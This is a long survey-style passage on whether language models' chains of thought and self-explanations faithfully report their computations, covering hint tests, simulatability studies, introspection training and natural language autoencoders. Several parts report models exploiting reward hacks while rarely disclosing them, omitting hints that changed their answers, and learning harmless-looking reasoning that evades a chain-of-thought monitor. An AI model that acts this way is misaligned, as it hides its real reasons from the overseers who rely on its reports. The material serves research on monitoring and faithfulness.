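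The researchers then tried to increase disclosure through reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes. The disclosure rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also trained models in settings with a reward hack, an unintended way to get a high score. The models learned to exploit the hack but disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. Rewarding outcomes gave the models no direct incentive to mention how they had reached them.

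The disclosure rate depends heavily on the experiment, so no single percentage can describe how faithful R1's reasoning is. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) also used cues in MMLU questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. On 445 logic puzzles, Cornish and Rogers found that R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

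### Newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint design with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in total. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them.

When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. Across the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion and 35.5% for "consistency" hints.

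These rates also depend on the grader. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed little more than chance would predict. Grading differences of this size can't explain the full range from 40% to 90%, but they could explain small gaps between models.

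Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress the acknowledgement. The gap could also arise because final answers usually leave out most of the working. A keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions the hint only to reject it. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to people who see only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

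Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because they can only grade cases where the hint changes the answer. If a model ignores every hint, the test can't show whether its explanations are faithful. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network performs many computations at once, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still correctly report other factors that affected the answer.

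Researchers ran hint tests on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the model's chain of reasoning didn't mention the hint. The researchers then tested these supposedly unfaithful chains in two other ways. First, they replaced the chain with dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Second, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

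These results show that the chains had some connection to the answers. The omitted hint is still a problem, because a hint test keeps only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a chain that omits the hint leaves out more than a minor detail.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

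faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model chose the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or visual marks, drawing more samples made little difference.

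A model can score high at k = 16 even if it rarely mentions the hint. If 10 of 100 samples mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10, but faithful@16 is about 0.84. The measure shows that a model can produce a chain that mentions the hint, but a user normally sees only one chain. In this example, nine in ten users would see no mention of the hint.

They also report that chains of thought can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer even when they don't mention the hint. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for A, and those arguments then help to produce A, but a reader still wouldn't know why the model argued for A.

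### State over Tokens

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe in general terms how text can be useful to a model without explaining what the model did. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. Between memory losses, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold what the person needs to continue, but not the mental arithmetic that produced each word, and the person might use private abbreviations.

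In the same way, a language model applies a function M to the text so far, Sₖ, and adds the resulting token:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The symbol ⊕ means appending the new token to the text. The text is the only new information that passes from one step to the next. The model can recompute everything else from it, and storing past activations only avoids that recomputation. Levy and colleagues therefore call the text the "state" of the computation.

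Their main example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones. For 42, it multiplies pairs from opposite ends of the list and adds the results:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers to find 42, but if it prints only the sequence, a reader can't tell how it found 42. A different program could print the same sequence by calculating each number from a direct formula, which here gives 252/6 = 42. Reading a chain of thought as a complete account is the same mistake as inferring the program's method from this list.

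The model may also use the words differently from how a reader would. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would print 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still calculate correctly. Similarly, a phrase such as "I need to reconsider" could have a function in the model's computation that differs from its ordinary meaning.

The argument shows that text can be useful without being a faithful explanation, but not how often models depart from the ordinary meaning of their words. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is evidence against the model they studied using a private code that rewording would break, and the mistake they inserted affected the answer much as its ordinary meaning would suggest. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human language may encourage models to use words in their usual sense. They leave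 open whether the same text can ever serve both as efficient working memory and as a full description of the work.

### Whether to call it an explanation

Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 for medical papers and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

They consider a chain faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer, and it includes all the relevant causes. They allow some flexibility on the last condition, since a chain can be informative without matching every internal operation.

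Their definition is stricter than the one used so far because it requires sound reasoning. If a model relied on a bad argument, a chain of thought that reported the argument accurately would still not meet the definition. Some of their examples are therefore evidence of poor reasoning as much as of poor reporting.

One of their examples does point to missing steps. In its chain of thought, the model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next calculation without noting the change. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so something outside the text must have supplied the 13.

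Barez and colleagues suspect that the structure of the networks is part of the reason a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems, all at the same time. A chain of thought that describes one of these routes leaves out the others, and deleting the step it mentions may not change the answer, because another route still produces 12. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from small models.

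Some researchers recommend using chains of thought to communicate, but not treating them as proof of how a model works without further checks. One check they propose is a second model trained to distinguish chains that affected the answer from plausible substitutes that did not. This second model would also need testing, because it could learn to recognise the style of the substitutes instead.

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases but justifies it with textbook medicine, a doctor can still check the justification against the patient. This works when the justification contains everything the doctor needs to judge the diagnosis. But in the pneumonia case, a justification citing the patient's age and blood pressure would pass the check, and the doctor would still miss the asthma.

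Baker and colleagues give a different reason for keeping the text, which is that a chain of thought can help a monitor spot misbehaviour without mirroring the whole computation. But in their experiments, when a monitor's verdict on the chain became part of the training reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave.

### Predicting behaviour from self-explanations

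The best evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., February 2026), which reports a simulatability test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model, the predictor, then received a similar case that differed in at most two recorded features. It predicted the first model's decision for that case, once without the explanation and once with it. Most of the similar cases came from real datasets, which avoids the odd sentences that random word insertions can create. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors.

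Their measure is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

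A plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision. For this comparison, they used the top three models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
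| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The Gemma models wrote no separate reasoning, so access to a chain of thought can't explain why their own explanations did better.

The advantage is small compared with the benefit of having any explanation. For GPT-5, another model's explanations supplied 31.7 of the 35.9 points, or 88%. A different capable model could therefore have written most of what helped the predictors. The other model had only given the same answer to one question and hadn't been trained on the first model's behaviour. Using a model with that training would be a harder test of privileged access.

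The averages also combine subjects with very different results. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes cases but 6.0% on moral dilemmas about who should die in a car crash. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue straight.

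### How both findings can hold

The hint experiments and the prediction study test different properties of an explanation. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from a patient's record and cites age and chest pain. If its predictions usually depend on those features, the explanation will help someone predict the model's output for similar patients.

Now suppose the prompt also says that a senior consultant suspects heart disease, and this remark changes the model's answer but not its explanation. The explanation still helps predict the effect of age in other cases, but it omits the reason for this decision, so it would fail a hint test. The prediction study would probably not detect the problem, because it changed the recorded features of a case and never added or removed a consultant's opinion.

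The two kinds of test also count different cases. Chen and colleagues calculated disclosure rates only for answers that a hint had changed, while Mayne and colleagues averaged over ordinary cases, in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. If a hint decides one answer in a hundred, explanations can omit it every time and still be helpful for the other ninety-nine.

A hospital testing such a system could combine the methods by varying the age and chest pain, as in the prediction study, and then adding and removing the consultant's opinion. It would report the results for each kind of change separately, because in an average, good predictions about age could offset a failure to mention the consultant's opinion.

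## Training a model to report its own computations

When a model's explanation omits a hint that affected its answer, the model may be unable to detect the hint's effect, or it may detect the effect but not report it. Asking the model again can't show which is true. Researchers can instead measure what affected the answer, train the model on the measurements, and test whether it correctly reports what affected its answers in new cases.

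### Reports without training

Lindsey (2025) used concept injection to test what models can report about their activations without special training. A researcher takes a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread, adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. The researcher knows which concept was added, so they can check the model's answer. Lindsey found that models could sometimes report the added concept.

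A full report requires the model to detect a change and identify it. The model might name the right concept without detecting the change, since adding a pattern for bread can make it write about bread either way. In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald separated the two abilities and found that a model can detect a change without reliably identifying it.

Suppose a concept is injected into a model in 100 runs, and the model reports a change in 40 of them but names the right concept in only 4. In 100 normal runs, it never reports a change. When this model reports "something changed, and it was about bread", we have good reason to believe that something changed, but the concept it names is mostly a guess.

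Models that haven't been trained to report their own computations are bad at identifying what affected their ordinary answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked Qwen3-8B how its answers to exam questions would change if they removed a hint. About half of the hints had changed the answer, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

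### The recipe

Li and colleagues call the model they want to explain the target and the model they train to explain it the explainer. The hint questions show how the training works:

1. Measure something about the target with an outside method. For example, run it on a question with the hint "The answer is B", and again without the hint. Suppose it answers B the first time and C the second.
2. Turn the result into a question and an answer. The question is how the output would change without the hint, and the answer is that it would change to C.
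3. Fine-tune the explainer, which can be a copy of the target, on many such pairs.
4. Test the explainer on questions that it did not see in training, and compare its answers with new measurements.

Training minimises this loss:

L = −E_q[log p(E = T(M, q) | q)]

Here M is the target, q is a question about it, and T is the measuring method, so T(M, q) is the measured answer. The explainer gives that answer with probability p, and E_q averages over the questions. The loss is 0.11 if the explainer gives the measured answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. Training minimizes the loss, which raises the probability of the measured answer.

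The correct answers used in training come from measurements of the target model's own behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than from human-written explanations. If the measuring method makes errors, these answers will contain them, and the explainer can learn them too.

### Describing internal features

Li and colleagues began with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, which for Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers inserted this list into the explainer's input where a word would normally go and asked what the feature meant.

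The training answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features with automatically written descriptions. Li and colleagues kept 1,550 features for testing and scored the explainers' descriptions in two ways. A language model rated how closely each one matched the stored description. A second model, the simulator, used the explainer's description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which mix many features and which the explainers were not trained on.

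The target in this table is Llama-3.1-8B, and all scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Judge, features | Simulator, features | Simulator, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (earlier version) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained further to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
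| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbours method finds the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description. Llama's lead of almost 18 points over this method is good evidence that it learned more than a list of descriptions. Training helped much less on whole activations. The untrained model already scored 43.3 there, though Li and colleagues used the best of its five attempts.

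Li and colleagues read 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. They attributed more than 40 of the zeros to poor reference descriptions, about 27 to the explainer, and about 18 to features too rarely active to describe well. In one case, a feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the reference description was about computational terms.

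The explainer also scored slightly higher than the reference descriptions on the simulator test, 45.1 to 43.3. It may have learned the common pattern in the descriptions and ignored some of the random mistakes. But it would also have learned any mistake that the labelling method made consistently. Checking only the cases that scored zero would not reveal such a mistake, because the explainer and the reference would agree.

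These descriptions also leave out how a feature affects the model's output. "City names" describes the inputs that activate a feature, but that feature could be active while the model answers a question and have no effect on the answer.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Li and colleagues therefore trained explainers to predict the results of two kinds of intervention, this time with Qwen3-8B as the main target.

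The first was activation patching. The target received an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and a short list of possible answers. The researchers replaced the target's activations at one word across a block of layers with activations from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be afterwards.

The second was removing a hint from an exam question. A prediction counted as correct only if the explainer got both the change and the resulting answer right.

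| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

When Llama was the target, the order reversed, and Llama explained itself better than Qwen explained it. Llama scored 48.6% on patching and 63.8% on hints, compared with 41.7% and 56.7% for Qwen.

A further experiment suggests that the patching explainers did not rely much on reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activation, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. Most of its success must have come from the sentence and the location of the patch. An explainer might learn, for instance, that changes usually matter at the name of the city but not at the word "of".

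A copy of the target has an advantage on the hint questions because it can work out its answer without the hint and compare that with its answer with the hint. It would be predicting the hint's effect by running much the same process again, without any record of what happened the first time. Such a prediction could still be very useful. For example, a hospital could ask whether a diagnosis would have been different without the consultant's opinion, and a reliable answer would provide the kind of information that the chains of thought in the hint experiments usually omitted.

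But the hospital has to suspect that the consultant's opinion affected the decision before it can ask about it. The question put to the explainer already includes the possible cause, so answering it is much easier than explaining a decision from scratch. Nobody reading the biased prompts used by Turpin and colleagues would have known to ask about the pattern of answer letters.

### Testing privileged access

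A model has privileged access if it can explain itself better than another model trained on the same evidence can explain it. This matters for oversight because, without privileged access, an independent model could explain the first one just as well, and nobody would need to rely on a model's account of itself.

Li and colleagues' best evidence for privileged access is that Qwen and Llama each predicted the effects of interventions on themselves better than the other model did. Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final judge score for explaining its own features. Qwen, explaining the same Llama features, reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

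Being the same model as the target can't be what matters most for describing its features, because a closely related model can do as well or better. Llama-3-8B and the Instruct version described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the target, its Instruct version scored 57.1, well above Gemma-2-9B's own 43.5.

Llama-3.1-70B is more capable than the target, but it represents information with 8,192 numbers at each position instead of 4,096, and the same pattern of numbers means something different in each model. The researchers added a matrix to convert the target's activations to the larger model's format. When the matrix started from random values, the larger model's judge score was 63.9.

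They then trained the matrix in advance to make the converted activations match the larger model's own activations on the same text. The score rose to 74.1, closing about 10 points of a 12-point gap. This training gave the larger model no more information about the target's features, so much of its earlier difficulty had been in reading the converted activations.

The gap on whole activations was harder to close. Alignment raised the larger model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, still well below the target's 49.7. The aligned activations were far from a perfect match, so the remaining gap could come from either poor alignment or something only the target can do. Li and colleagues did not report the same alignment for Qwen, so Qwen's lower scores on the feature task are weak evidence of privileged access.

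On the hint task, Qwen beat Llama by 25 points at predicting Qwen's behaviour, the largest advantage in either intervention task. Alignment can't explain this result, because the explainer received only text. A copy of Qwen probably tends to choose the same answers as Qwen, which would help it predict them. Li and colleagues did not report results for a close relative of Qwen on this task, so such a model might have done as well.

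Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not explaining "itself" in the strictest sense. The target stayed frozen while the explainer's weights changed, so the explainer ended up describing the model as it was before training. Suppose the target would answer C without the hint, but training changes the explainer so that it would now answer B. If the explainer reports C, it describes the target correctly but not its own current behavior.

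An engineer could keep the frozen model for decisions and use the trained copy to explain them. This is closer to a post-hoc method in which the explainer starts from the same weights as the model it explains. Using the trained copy for both would require new measurements of its behaviour.

### Training a model to mention its influences

A good explanation should also mention important influences even when nobody asks about them. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two ways and found a gap between detecting an influence and disclosing it.

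In the first experiment, researchers inserted a random word or someone's opinion into a question. They fine-tuned the model to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. For Qwen, the correlation between its replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words, and from about zero to 0.59 for opinions. The paper's text and tables give different figures for Llama, so Qwen's are safer to use.

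This training did not carry over to ordinary explanations. When the same models had to explain their answers in their own words, they often gave generic reasons or claimed that the inserted word had made no difference.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt. Each explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the model's answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The training and test questions came from e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. Cheah and colleagues then measured Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

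| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The improvement on familiar datasets is large, especially for opinions. Cheah and colleagues emphasise the score of 0.69 on new datasets, but only one of the four trained models came near it. The two models trained on random words scored below 0.1 on the new datasets, little better than chance.

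Transfer between the two types of insertion was also weak, and the paper's text and results table disagree about its direction. In the text, Cheah and colleagues report that Llama scored 0.18 on opinions after training on random words. They take this as a sign that the model had learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure, since random words offer no fixed phrase to memorise. The table instead gives 0.18 for training on opinions and testing on random words. For the direction described in the text, it gives 0.06, compared with 0.04 before training. If the table is right, the argument for a general rule loses its main evidence.

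The reward also has a gap, because it depends on whether the inserted word appears in the explanation but not on the explanation's claims about that word. In one question, Remy was in a hurry and "cut to the chase" when giving directions, and a model had to choose what Remy would do next. When the word "tutorially" was inserted into one of the options, the model switched from that option to one about making sure the directions were accurate.

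After training, the model's explanation was that Remy would continue without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This earned the full reward because it included the word "tutorially". However, the explanation contradicted the answer the model had just chosen and didn't identify "tutorially" as the cause of the switch.

Cheah and colleagues checked whether the trained models were using cruder tricks. The models did not copy noticeably more of the prompt when they correctly mentioned an influence, but their explanations became shorter, particularly when they did not mention the insertion. Shorter explanations avoid false mentions but may also omit context that a reader needs.

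Training may also have produced some of the gain by moving the models' decisions closer to the original model's records of which insertions mattered, since the rewards relied on those records. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from this rather than from improved disclosure.

### Supervised training on the explanation itself

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, provide evidence that supervised training can teach disclosure without reinforcement learning. They gave the model explanations to imitate instead of the yes-or-no answers used to teach detection.

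To build an explanation, they masked each word of a text in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

I(w) = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text with w masked)

Suppose a model is 95% confident that "I hate waking up early" is negative. If masking "hate" lowers this to 40% and masking "early" lowers it to 93%, the words' influences are 0.55 and 0.02, so the training explanation would be "hate".

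Doi and colleagues trained Tulu-2, a model family with versions of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and used three styles of explanation. The model could name the most influential word, rewrite the text with that word masked, or replace the word so that the answer would change, as in "I love waking up early". They counted an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer.

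Faithfulness improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the 13-billion-parameter model classified the sentiment of short posts, the share of faithful replacements rose from 30% to 60%. Training in one style also helped with other styles. A model trained only to name influential words became better at editing texts to change its answer, although editing required it to write a new sentence. Improvements on new tasks were less consistent and appeared mainly when the model named words.

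Cheah and colleagues' supervised models learned to answer yes or no and got better at that, while Doi and colleagues' models practised giving the explanation and got better at explaining. This difference in training makes the contrast in Cheah and colleagues' results easier to interpret. The form of the training answer may matter as much as the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning, though the two studies used different models and tests.

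Like other deletion tests, the one used by Doi and colleagues can fail a correct explanation when another word is enough to keep the answer the same. In a sample of sentiment texts, even the explanations constructed for the smaller model's training passed only 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the model's original explanations.

A model can also pass a faithfulness test more often because its decisions have become less stable. After the larger model was trained to name influential words, its faithfulness score on sorting news articles rose from 0.19 to 0.28, but its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. Doi and colleagues do not consider the accuracy losses serious. But if the model had become less sure of its answers, removing a word might change them more easily, whichever word it named.

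### Turning activations into words and back

All these methods need a measured answer for every training question, which limits them to things researchers already know how to measure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built at Anthropic, that avoids this requirement. It puts an activation into words, then tests the description by trying to recover the activation from it.

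A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both based on copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a new activation. The training loss is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstructed one:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

In this formula, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making a description more likely if it led to a smaller error than other descriptions of the same activation.

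Researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. They divide the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the reconstruction error is 3 and the error from guessing the average is 10, the FVE is 0.7.

The loss doesn't require readable text, so the two parts could in principle learn to communicate in a code of meaningless words. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its usual way of writing. The first stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

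They also looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. These changes caused only small losses, so the reconstructor was mostly using meaning that survives translation. This is evidence against a code in the exact wording, but it does little to show whether the meaning is correct.

Other experiments tested whether a description was connected to the target's behaviour. In one, the target, Claude Opus 4.6, had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer described a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the target's activations. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the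 model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half of its completions matched the edit, ending in "mouse" or "house".

An edit about mice might make a model write "mouse" even if the model had no plan. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The model had to give an odd number, but it was also told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't specify a number.

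### When a false description reconstructs well

In *Natural language autoencoders*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic report that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. In one of their tests, the accuracy of classifying texts from the descriptions rose from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6. But the share of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same throughout training, so a description can become more useful for a test while still getting many details wrong.

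The Opus descriptions were most reliable about general themes. A description might be right that a passage was about Korean historical records but mention a king or a book that did not appear in it. Claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, describes a more direct test with two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary descriptions of the input texts, and the other from descriptions that Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false. After both autoencoders went through reinforcement learning, a language model checked their claims against the original texts.

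| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made true claims about ten times as often as the other, so good reconstruction is not enough to show that a description is true. In the ordinary system, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction but reduced the share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

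Training did remove material that didn't help. In another experiment, Claude ended every starting description with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, probably because a constant sentence carries no information about a particular activation. A false statement that varies with the input can still carry information, so minimizing the loss doesn't require removing it.

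Suppose a verbalizer describes every recipe as a text about dogs and every legal contract as a text about boats. The reconstructor can learn to turn "dogs" into the activation for a recipe and "boats" into the activation for a contract. Reconstruction would be accurate even though every description would be false. Translating "dogs" into French would not break this code, so the translation test would not detect it.

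The actual systems were less extreme. Even when Claude made false statements, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which seems to provide much of the information needed. Another autoencoder, trained using only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The first two paragraphs could therefore be wrong with little effect on the score.

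This evidence comes from one small model and a reduced training set. The Opus autoencoder was more accurate. The text supported about 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen system, so FVE can't be used to rank autoencoders by truthfulness either.

Researchers can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but they need an experiment, like the one with rewards and penalties, to check a claim such as "the model suspects that this is a test." In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for a fault in the training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

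## Using explanations to guide learning

Researchers used explanations to trace Opus 4.6's Russian answers to a fault in the training data, but explanations can also be used directly in training. The system explains a decision, a person or another program scores or corrects the explanation, and the system is updated based on that feedback. This can make the system more accurate, but it also pushes the explanations towards whatever scores well, which may not be the truth.

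### Learning from one example by proving it

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described how a program can learn a general concept from a single example. The program uses rules about the subject to prove that the example fits the concept, then generalises the proof. Other learning programs of the time compared many examples to find what they had in common.

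The classic case is learning to recognise a cup. The program starts with four things:

- **Goal concept:** a cup is an object that is liftable, stable and an open vessel.
- **Training example:** an object called OBJ1 belongs to Edgar, is light, and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that points upwards.
- **Domain theory:** a light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with an upward-pointing hollow is an open vessel.
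- **Operationality criterion:** the finished definition may mention only structural features that a program can recognise by sight.

The program first proves that OBJ1 is a cup. OBJ1 is light and has a handle, so it is liftable. Its flat bottom makes it stable, and its hollow makes it an open vessel. The proof doesn't use the fact that Edgar owns OBJ1, so the program drops that fact. The program then replaces OBJ1 with a variable, which gives the definition "anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup".

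Replacing names with variables isn't always enough to generalize an explanation. In another example, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. A box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 sits on an end table, and the domain theory assumes that end tables weigh 5. The program proves this is safe by showing that the box weighs 0.1, which is less than 5. It then works backwards through the rules to find the general condition that volume times density must be less than 5. A program that learned by comparing examples would have to consider a huge number of simpler features before trying that product.

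An explanation of this kind is the actual reason for what the program learned, because the program derived the definition from the proof. But the definition can only be as good as the theory. A light bucket with a handle and a flat bottom also satisfies the definition, so the program would classify it as a cup and could prove that it is one. The definition also leaves out cups without handles, since the proof covers only objects that qualify for the same reasons as OBJ1.

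As with XPLAIN, someone has to write the theory first. ANALOGY, an earlier program by Winston and colleagues, had no general rules and explained the cup by comparing it with stored objects, such as a brick whose flat bottom made it stable. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this gives a plausible explanation but not a proof. DeJong and Mooney's *Explanation-Based Learning*, in the journal's next issue, listed six problems with Mitchell and colleagues' framework, including its treatment of operationality and learning by observation.

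### A learner and a critic

People also seem to learn by explaining. In 1994, Chi and colleagues asked one group of eighth-grade students to explain each line of a text on blood circulation to themselves as they read. Another group read the text twice without being asked to explain it. Both groups took a test before and after reading, and the students who explained the text improved more.

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, cite this research as the motivation for a training method called LSX. The method pairs a learner, which makes the decisions, with a critic, which tries to do the same task using the learner's explanations. Training has four steps, and the last three can repeat:

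1. **Fit.** The learner trains on the task in the ordinary way, for example by classifying images.
2. **Explain.** The learner explains its decisions on a set of examples.
3. **Reflect.** The critic attempts the task from the explanations, and its success becomes the score.
4. **Revise.** The learner trains further, to do the task well and to give explanations that score well.

After training, the learner works without the critic.

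In the simplest version, both are small image networks of the same design. The explanation is a map that gives each pixel a number:

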